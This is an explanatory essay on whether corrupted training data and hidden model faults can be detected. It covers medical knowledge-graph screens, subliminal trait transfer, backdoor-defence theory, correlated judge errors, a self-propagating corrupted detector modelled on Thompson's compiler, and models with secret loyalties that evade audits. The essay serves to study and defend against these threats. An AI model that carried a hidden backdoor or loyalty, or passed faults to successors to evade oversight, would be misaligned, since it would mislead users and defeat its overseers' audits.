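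The screen's F1 score of 85.7% is only about three points above the roughly 83% that flagging every passage would have given. In normal use, where most answers are harmless, most of its flags would be wrong. Its 91.9% detection rate is still useful if the system only asks a doctor to look again, but blocking every flagged answer would make a medical assistant almost useless.

Most of the screen's mistakes on real passages probably came from turning ordinary sentences into triplets and from facts missing from the graph, rather than from the lookup itself. In another test, Alber and colleagues skipped GPT-4, took triplets straight from the graph, and scrambled some to make them false. The screen caught 98.8% of the false triplets and wrongly flagged almost none of the true ones.

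The screen would almost certainly have flagged bixonimania, because no graph compiled before the hoax could contain it. It would also have flagged any real disease described for the first time that year. But a graph that updates automatically could take in the Cureus article as evidence that bixonimania exists. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, examine whether an attacker could corrupt medical knowledge graphs through the papers used to build them.

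Deciding in advance which sources to trust has a similar weakness. Alber and colleagues sorted the sources in the Pile into "stable" ones, where someone checks what goes in, and "vulnerable" ones, such as general web pages. Sorting sources this way is easy and needs no model. The bixonimania blog posts would have fallen in the vulnerable group, but the journal article, which had passed peer review, would probably have counted as stable.

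Despite these faults, the graph's flags are much easier to check than a learned judge's. For each flag, a doctor can see which claim the screen extracted and which fact it failed to find. If GPT-4 misread the sentence, the doctor can ignore the flag, and if the graph lacks a true fact, an editor can add it without retraining anything.

Fixed rules can be wrong too, but their mistakes are easier to see. The researchers drafted a list of relationships that should never hold together. Under one rule, a drug could not both treat a condition and be unsuitable for patients who have it. But beta blockers treat stable heart failure and can be dangerous when it suddenly gets worse, a problem that a heart specialist reading the list would notice at once. The researchers left these rules out of the final screen because they would have been impractical for a graph with many kinds of relationship.

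### Who chooses the reference

The main objection to these checks is that someone has to choose the reference, and a bad choice could do more damage than a bad detector. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, proposed giving much of that choice to a model. In June 2025 he announced on X that Grok would rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage.

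Musk has a point about the garbage in training data, but under his plan Grok would write the reference it is checked against. If Grok mistook a true statement for an error and deleted it, the next Grok would learn from a corpus without that statement. The new model would agree perfectly with the new corpus, so only someone who had kept the original text could discover the mistake.

The nearest public test of the idea is Grokipedia, a Grok-generated online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared it with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025) and found that much of its text was derived from Wikipedia's. But Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Articles on elected officials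 and controversial topics differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles did.

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources partly assumes that Wikipedia is the better reference. The study also used quality ratings by outside scholars, which pointed the same way. Grokipedia's citations of Stormfront are also hard to defend as corrections of anyone's errors. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia in some of its answers, so one company's choice of reference is already affecting another company's model.

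Wikipedia also has plenty of errors, and models can help find them. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), by Semnani and colleagues, describes a tool that takes a claim from one article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages and looks for contradictions, which people then check. Using a random sample of claims, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they had the tool.

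Without people to check the results, the best system for detecting contradictions had an AUROC of 75.1%, where 50% is no better than guessing. That is good enough to tell an editor where to look, but far too unreliable for rewriting an encyclopedia automatically. A contradiction also doesn't show which statement is wrong, and a falsehood that every article repeats produces no contradiction. Hershkovitz warns that human analysts and AI systems both rely on sources such as Wikipedia, so a falsehood in those sources could mislead both.

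### Errors, outdated facts and disputes

How far a detector can settle a contradiction depends on what caused it. The simplest cause is an error, meaning a statement that was never true. If two articles give different birth years for the same person, the birth certificate will usually show which is wrong. A detector can settle such cases automatically if it has access to the right record and can tell which person the article means. Bixonimania was also an error, but in the first weeks no record existed that could settle it. The detector could report only that it had found no independent evidence, which would not show that the disease was invented.

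An outdated fact was once true. A 2015 article may contradict a 2025 article about a city's population, although each is accurate for its own year. A detector can settle these cases too, but only if the claim and the reference are both dated. Provenance records help because they can show when someone wrote or last changed a document. Adding the date to the older article is enough, and deleting the article would be a mistake because the model needs it to answer questions about the past.

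Medical advice is harder to check because some articles can keep repeating old advice, without noting the change, after a new guideline replaces it. A graph that stores only "drug, may treat, disease" has no place for a date. Its maintainers have to remove outdated triplets by hand or record the period when each one holds.

In a dispute, informed people disagree about what the evidence shows, or about values and definitions that no evidence could settle. Historians may accept every document about a war and still disagree about its main cause. A detector can identify a dispute and list who holds each view. If it labels one side as corrupted, that label reflects the opinion of whoever built the detector or chose its reference.

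Without noticing, a developer can easily build a detector that treats unsettled claims as false. As a comparison for their knowledge graph, Alber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge medical statements directly and told it to answer "false" to anything still under research or debate. That may be a sensible precaution for a system that advises patients, but using the same instructions to clean a training set would remove both sides of every open medical question, along with most new discoveries.

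Whoever runs the detector decides, in practice, what counts as corrupted. Wikipedia makes many of these decisions in public, where editors can see each change, argue about it and reverse it. An AI company that filters its training data usually does this in private, and the people who wrote the deleted pages never find out. The company could publish its list of references and a log of what it removed, and let people appeal. For disputed claims, it could keep both sides in the data and label who holds each view.

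## Can corruption be seen at all?

How much a learned detector can contribute depends on whether corruption leaves a trace it can find, and on whether its errors are independent of the target model's. The question of traces comes first because even a detector with fully independent errors needs something to detect. Some models have acquired a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption, made by supporters of screening, that a harmful document contains something recognisably harmful.

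### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) stating that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, then discard every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without giving it the system prompt, then ask it for its favourite animal.

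In the *Nature* study, student models of a teacher model that favoured owls mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the strict filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data. The trait also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

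A preference for a particular animal is harmless, but the team found the same effect with a misaligned teacher. According to a Japanese summary from Nature Asia, that teacher's students produced harmful output even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes how the original team looked for clues to the trait in the numbers. Another model judged the data and could not identify the trait. Putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, which is called in-context learning, did not reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the trait did not depend simply on which numbers the teacher favoured. The failed attempts to detect the trait matter for screening because a judge also reads documents without training on them.

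The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses matching models in its main experiments. It also trains control students on numbers from the same model without the preference, to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

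### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and his co-authors proved part of the explanation mathematically. Suppose both models start from the same parameters θ, and acquiring the trait has moved the teacher a small distance *d*, to θ + *d*. Take any input, and let *J* be the table of numbers that shows how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

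*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|².

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's animal preferences. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The original paper also showed this with small networks for recognising handwritten digits, where skills passed from teacher to student through meaningless data when both networks had started from the same random parameters.

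The proof covers one small training step by a student that copies the teacher's exact outputs. The language model experiments instead trained the student for many steps on text sampled from the teacher. Nature Asia reports that the researchers still considered the mechanism unclear.

One early theory of how traits pass from teacher to student was that certain tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as "087" more likely. Hadley and Gultepe cite later experiments by Schrodi and others in which traits passed without the proposed cause of this entanglement. Schrodi's team traced most of the effect to the small fraction of tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Nief and colleagues add that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect.

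Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. A model that favors cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such learned associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the model's parameters should weaken its transfer from teacher to student. The researchers added the same noise to both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model probably play a key role. This would explain why an outside reader finds nothing, since only a model with the same accidental connections can use the signal.

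Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter whose size depends on its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles in one Qwen model, and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on one set of numbers, the model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with its usual system prompt and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

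This makes accidental transfer look fragile, but an auditor who left out the system prompt could have passed that model as clean. The strongest results in the *Nature* study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its training method. Negative results need caution too, because Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised the same model's preference for some animals to almost 100%.

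Subliminal learning may not always require a shared starting model either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a 2026 finding that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different designs. A developer therefore can't rule out subliminal learning just by using another company's model to write the training data.

### Finding a trait that readers miss

The trait must leave some trace in the numbers, or training on them would have no effect. Several teams have found this trace by using a model to measure what the data would teach. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, which searches for a written prompt that captures the effect of a dataset. On number data from a biased Qwen model, the recovered prompts named the hidden animal. When the researchers replaced some of the 10,000 examples with unbiased numbers,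 the prompts began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased examples as it took to begin changing the student's preference.

Hadley and Gultepe looked at the gradients that the data produced in the original model. When the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, the average gradient pointed partly in that vector's direction. The original model's activity while reading the same data did not correlate with the vector. This is encouraging for data auditing, but the gradient result applies only to teachers biased by steering, and an auditor would need to know which directions to look for.

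Another method needs no description of the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in all eight kinds of task it tested, including number sequences, code and reasoning about everyday questions. Its detector identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the tasks. The researchers had built the datasets to carry a preference for an animal, so the results don't show whether the method works on traits that nobody planted.

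An auditor can also examine the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the part of an image generator that reads the user's request. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. Using their "weight lens", they identified nearly every student's trait from the parameters of a single trained model, including traits that did not show up in the images. An auditor should also look for related preferences, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that these can rise along with the teacher's exact trait.

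Traits can also pass from one model to another through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models on the scores that a judge model gave to their answers. The judge's trait passed to the student through the scores alone in some combinations of traits and models but not in others. A detector that only flags documents isn't used this way, but a developer who trains a target model to earn good scores from a detector could pass on the detector's traits.

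Most subliminal learning experiments involve no attacker. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven data-level defences against deliberate poisoning and found a poisoned fine-tuning set that survived them all. They recommend adding audits after training and methods that examine a model's internals. Other data filters might catch such poisoning, but passing today's filters does not prove that a dataset is safe.

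### A game between attacker and defender

Examining the finished model also has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant backdoors that no feasible test will detect.

That is a result about deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. A monitor checking incoming prompts is in a similar position. Their analysis takes the form of a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

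1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how often each input occurs and picks an original function *f* from an agreed class.
2. Chance selects the trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

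The defender can inspect the function and see its answers on as many random inputs as needed. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender couldn't tell them apart.

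With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the size of the class, measured by its VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. An attacker can change any single answer on those inputs and still have a function in the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of *d*ε, until it falls to one half, the same as a coin toss.

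To do this, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones. If the new function disagrees with the suspect function on the input in question, the disagreement counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and follows the majority. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each vote then uses about 200,000 answers, and the proof guarantees the defender a chance of winning of at least about 98.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing. A rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game because the attacker has to choose a more unusual function.

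Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions. If *d* were a billion, the same 98.5% guarantee would require a backdoor that affects no more than one input in a trillion. The voting method is also too slow to be practical. When Christiano and colleagues limited the defender to a feasible amount of computation, they found that defence is possible for any class that a program can learn efficiently. But for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits, an attacker can scramble the function so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance, again under cryptographic assumptions.

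Backdoors are much easier to detect in some classes of model. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches an answer. If every combination of yes and no is equally likely, the probability that an input reaches a particular answer after 30 questions is one in 2³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million will need 30 questions or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions, so the defender can detect it by counting them. This method examines how the tree reached its answer, which gives some theoretical support to reading a model's internals.

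Christiano and colleagues caution against applying the game directly to trained models. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although a network may still be very hard to interpret. An accidental fault also has no randomly chosen trigger. But a developer usually has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

### What an attacker can hide through data alone

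An outsider who posts poisoned web pages has far less control over the model than someone who trains it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether the outsider could still install a backdoor whose trigger rule nobody else can work out. For example, the rule might cover a whole writing style, so blocking one trigger would leave countless others.

Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, meaning the responses that those examples teach. If the poisoning succeeds, the model has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the model's parameters and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training.

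Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that someone has already found examples of the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. A buyer with no reason to suspect a backdoor has no examples, so the result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have records of inputs that set off the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the parameters or with the randomness used in training.

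### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a fault to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One approach starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, we pick a random number such as 47. We use the program to compute 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which wraps around to 83. We then use it to add 67 and 83, which gives 50. Each step has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even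 if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answers lie close to a linear formula. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, asks the model about those, and extends the line through the two answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each random input, taken alone, looks like an ordinary one, so an attacker who has corrupted the model's answers to only a few inputs will rarely affect the result, even if the attacker chose the suspicious input.

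With *n* input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within a distance δ only if the model is normally accurate to within δ/(20*n*). For 100 variables, the model has to be 2,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wants. An improved version loosens this requirement if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomial formulas and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. All of them require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with a sample of correctly labelled cases. They also require inputs spread evenly over a known range, and true answers that follow a known kind of pattern. The defender mostly has to assume that these two conditions hold. Nobody has shown that the answers of a general-purpose chatbot meet them.

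When the true answers follow no pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a model in this way takes about as many examples as training a new one. Many facts follow no pattern. For example, knowing that glaucoma and conjunctivitis are real diseases doesn't help a defender determine whether bixonimania is, so the defender could not use the model's answers about the first two to correct its answer about the third.

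### Where each kind of corruption shows

Corruption is visible in a single document when the fault is in the text itself. The bixonimania preprints named a university that does not exist, and the flaws in insecure code are in the code itself. Filters that remove whole subjects work for the same reason, because a page about dual-use biology is visibly about biology.

The judges that researchers have tried could not detect subliminal traits in single examples. These traits can be detected by measuring what a whole dataset would do to a particular model, or by examining the model after training. Many backdoors are also hard to identify from single examples. A poisoned document may look odd but gives little indication of what it will teach, whereas Microsoft's scanner and some of the searches in ToxScreen recovered triggers from finished models. Developers who want to catch these faults have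 to test the model, however good their data filters are.

Two kinds of corruption may not show in either the training data or the model's internals. One is a cryptographic backdoor, which requires an attacker who controls the training, so a buyer's best protection is to know who trained the model and how. The other is a well-written false claim on a subject that has no other sources. An attacker can plant such a claim just by publishing a web page, but exposing it requires evidence from outside the data and the model. For example, a doctor might look for patients with a made-up disease and find none.

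## Does the detector share the faults it looks for?

A second model can provide outside evidence against a false claim only if it has not also learned that claim. Suppose a developer asks a detector to check a chatbot's answer about bixonimania. If both models learned from the journal article that presented the disease as real, the detector will approve the answer, and the developer may take the two models' agreement as confirmation.

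A detector can easily share its target's faults, because most developers train on much the same web pages. Many models also have a common ancestor. A company may build the detector and the target from the same open-weight model, or train both on a third model's answers, and both can then inherit that model's faults. A detector that judges answers without a curated reference can compare them only with its own knowledge, so it tends to favour answers like its own.

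### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, on questions with three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they were choosing at random among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

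Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed somewhat more often. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes across companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A different developer's name on the detector is therefore weak evidence that it will make different mistakes.

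The team then used one model's answers to mark the other models' answers. This judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A detector weaker than its target may therefore flag some of the target's correct answers.

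Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Let *c*₁ be the chance that two models pick the same option when each picks according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. Let *c*₀ be the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Then

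CAPA = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀).

For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If they actually agree on 85%, their CAPA is 0.57. A CAPA of zero means they agree only as often as their accuracy implies.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without a list of correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate judges resemble other accurate models. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions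 of the questions and the small Qwen model only 41%.

The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers could not establish its cause. CAPA covers only questions with fixed options, so the trend may not hold for free-text answers.

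Recent models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where zero means independent errors and 1 means the models always fail together. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models.

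The 0.56 correlation may overstate how much these models' blind spots overlap, because the reference answers could contain mistakes. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. On most of the mislabelled pairs, both judges will be right and the test will count both as wrong. That alone would produce a measured correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely affected their results for a group of smaller models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less.

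Wrong answer keys could also exaggerate the similarity that Kim and Goel's teams found among the most accurate models. Wrong keys are less likely to explain the agreement among weaker models, which make many real mistakes. None of these studies tested planted falsehoods or backdoors, so a developer would have to measure how often two detectors miss the same ones.

### What two detectors miss together

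Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of faults, and the developer quarantines anything that either one flags. A fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of faults. If each has a miss rate *q* and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both detectors miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second detector still helps, but it leaves three times as many faults as an independent one would. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through would have to plant about 2,100 instead of 6,250.

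Adding a third detector makes the combined miss rate harder to predict. If each of the three misses 20% of faults and every pair jointly misses 12%, all three could miss anywhere from 4% to 12%. At 12%, the third also misses every fault that the other two both miss, so it catches nothing new. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general proof that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often every judge is wrong. A developer therefore has to count the cases that the whole group misses.

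In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli summarises this loss of information as an effective number of votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

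*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

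Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

Shared errors can also make a repair look more successful than it was. Suppose ten judges each compare a repaired model's answers with the original's on 100 questions. A question that misleads one judge may mislead several, so their 1,000 votes may not be independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on one category of questions, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, while counting each question only once reduced this to 52%.

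### When a detector filters the data for later models

Developers may use the same detector for several generations of models, and much of the data it filters will be text that earlier models wrote. This can prevent model collapse even if the detector is imperfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple classifier trained on examples that another model had labelled. Let *p* be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the share of correctly labelled examples that the detector keeps, and ψ the share of wrongly labelled ones that it keeps. With unlimited data, the new classifier learns the right rule if

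*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This condition means that more right labels than wrong ones pass the filter. If the detector keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as fewer than 75% of the original labels are wrong. Above that limit, the classifier learns the opposite of the right labels.

The result is less reassuring for a planted falsehood, because the shares are averages over all the data. If every article about bixonimania is false and the detector keeps them all, the next model will probably learn to treat the disease as real, however well the detector does on other subjects.

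A more capable model is not always a better filter. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 to summarise news articles, then had different models select its best summaries for further training. A version of Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected no better than random choice. Llama-2 selected better, apparently because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. This complicates the case for using an unrelated detector, though the experiment measured word overlap with human summaries, not the removal of falsehoods.

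Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined what happens after many rounds. In the simplest version of their setup, a model has to learn one number, θ, from examples in which *y* = θ*x* plus random noise. The first model estimates θ from real data. Each later model learns only from examples that the previous one generated and a detector accepted. The detector has its own belief about θ, written θ*ᵥ*, and accepts an example if

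|*y* − θ*ᵥx*| ≤ *r*|*x*| + *s*,

where *r* sets how strict it is and *s* allows for ordinary noise.

If the model's estimate is below the detector's belief, the detector rejects more of the examples with low values of *y*, and the remaining examples raise the next estimate. If the estimate is above the detector's belief, filtering lowers it. Filtering also removes some of the first model's random error, so the early rounds can bring the model closer to the truth. But Yi and colleagues prove that, as the amount of accepted data grows, the model's estimate converges to the detector's belief, θ*ᵥ*, whether or not that belief is correct. The estimate converges faster when the detector is stricter.

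Suppose the true value is 10, the detector's estimate is 11 and the first model's estimate is 8. For simplicity, assume there is no random noise and each round moves the first model's estimate a fifth of the way toward the detector's.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.60 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 9.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10.68 | 0.68 |
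| 20 | 10.97 | 0.97 |

The detector seems to work extremely well for five rounds. After that, it makes the model worse, although the model's final estimate is still better than its first. If the detector's own estimate had been 13, the model's final estimate would have been further from the truth than its first.

The proof assumes that the detector never changes and that no new real data arrives. Adding real data reduces the damage. The example would settle at 10.64 instead of 11 if a tenth of the data in every round were real and bypassed the detector, and at 10.17 if the share were half. This protection is weaker if the detector also filters the real data, as it would in most proposals for screening a training corpus.

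Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small model that generates images of handwritten digits. The first version was trained on 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a good detector, it came close to the quality of a model trained on 60,000. Detectors trained on fewer images led to smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse. The team also tested news summaries, but there the detector compared each summary with the correct one, so the test could not show how a mistaken detector would affect a language model.

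### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A developer could replace the detector before its mistakes accumulate. But if the old detector filtered the new one's training data, the new one may have learned the same mistakes. Someone could also corrupt a detector deliberately, so that it passes a hidden fault on to its successors.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem for ordinary software in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's example was a compiler with two hidden rules. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both rules again. He could then delete the rules from the compiler's source code. A programmer who read the source would find nothing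 wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another corrupted one.

A corrupted detector could work in much the same way. It would have to let through only the few hundred documents needed to give its successor the same fault. It would still catch every other kind of poison, so its detection rate on ordinary tests would hardly change.

David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

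1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should do what the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new machine code with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the two files should be identical. The method only works if compilation gives the same output every time. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden rules. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including a version of the widely used GCC. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source for faults.

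The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and software, which are far too large for a person to check by reading. Two training runs can produce different parameters even if nobody has tampered with either, because of random choices and small differences in how processors do arithmetic. If a developer filtered the same data with two different detectors and trained a model on each version, the models would differ even if both detectors were sound. The developer would have to compare the models' behaviour instead of their files, which would probably require another judge.

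Exact comparison does work for some steps. A developer can check hashes of the training data, and Liu and Tsai rebuilt compressed model files that matched the originals. With the right settings, an outsider could also rerun a detector on the same documents and confirm that it gives the same flags. This would prove that the developer used the detector it claimed to use, but not that the detector was sound.

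Wheeler's more general idea, that two imperfect tools can check each other if they don't share a hidden fault, applies better here. Filtering the same data with a second, unrelated detector takes less compute than training a second target model. But corrupted documents are so rare that nearly all the documents flagged by only one detector would still be sound. Removing everything that either detector flags would be more practical than reviewing each disagreement.

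### Secret loyalties

Thompson's problem becomes much more serious if the fault being passed on is a goal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, without telling the people who use or audit it. The model may act on this loyalty only when given a password, as with an ordinary backdoor, or it may look for chances to help its principal in every conversation.

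Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how, if AI systems come to do nearly all AI research, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors by interfering with their development. The detector would be an obvious place to do this, since it determines what those successors learn. *AI Integrity* (2026) puts sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out, and lists nation-states and company executives among those who might try.

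No commercial model has been confirmed to have a deliberate secret loyalty. The research agenda's nearest example is from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended, but it illustrates how a released model can favour one person's views without its developer announcing it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a secret loyalty to test whether auditors could detect it. The models, which had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician, but only under certain conditions. In new conversations that met those conditions, the models did this about 70% of the time.

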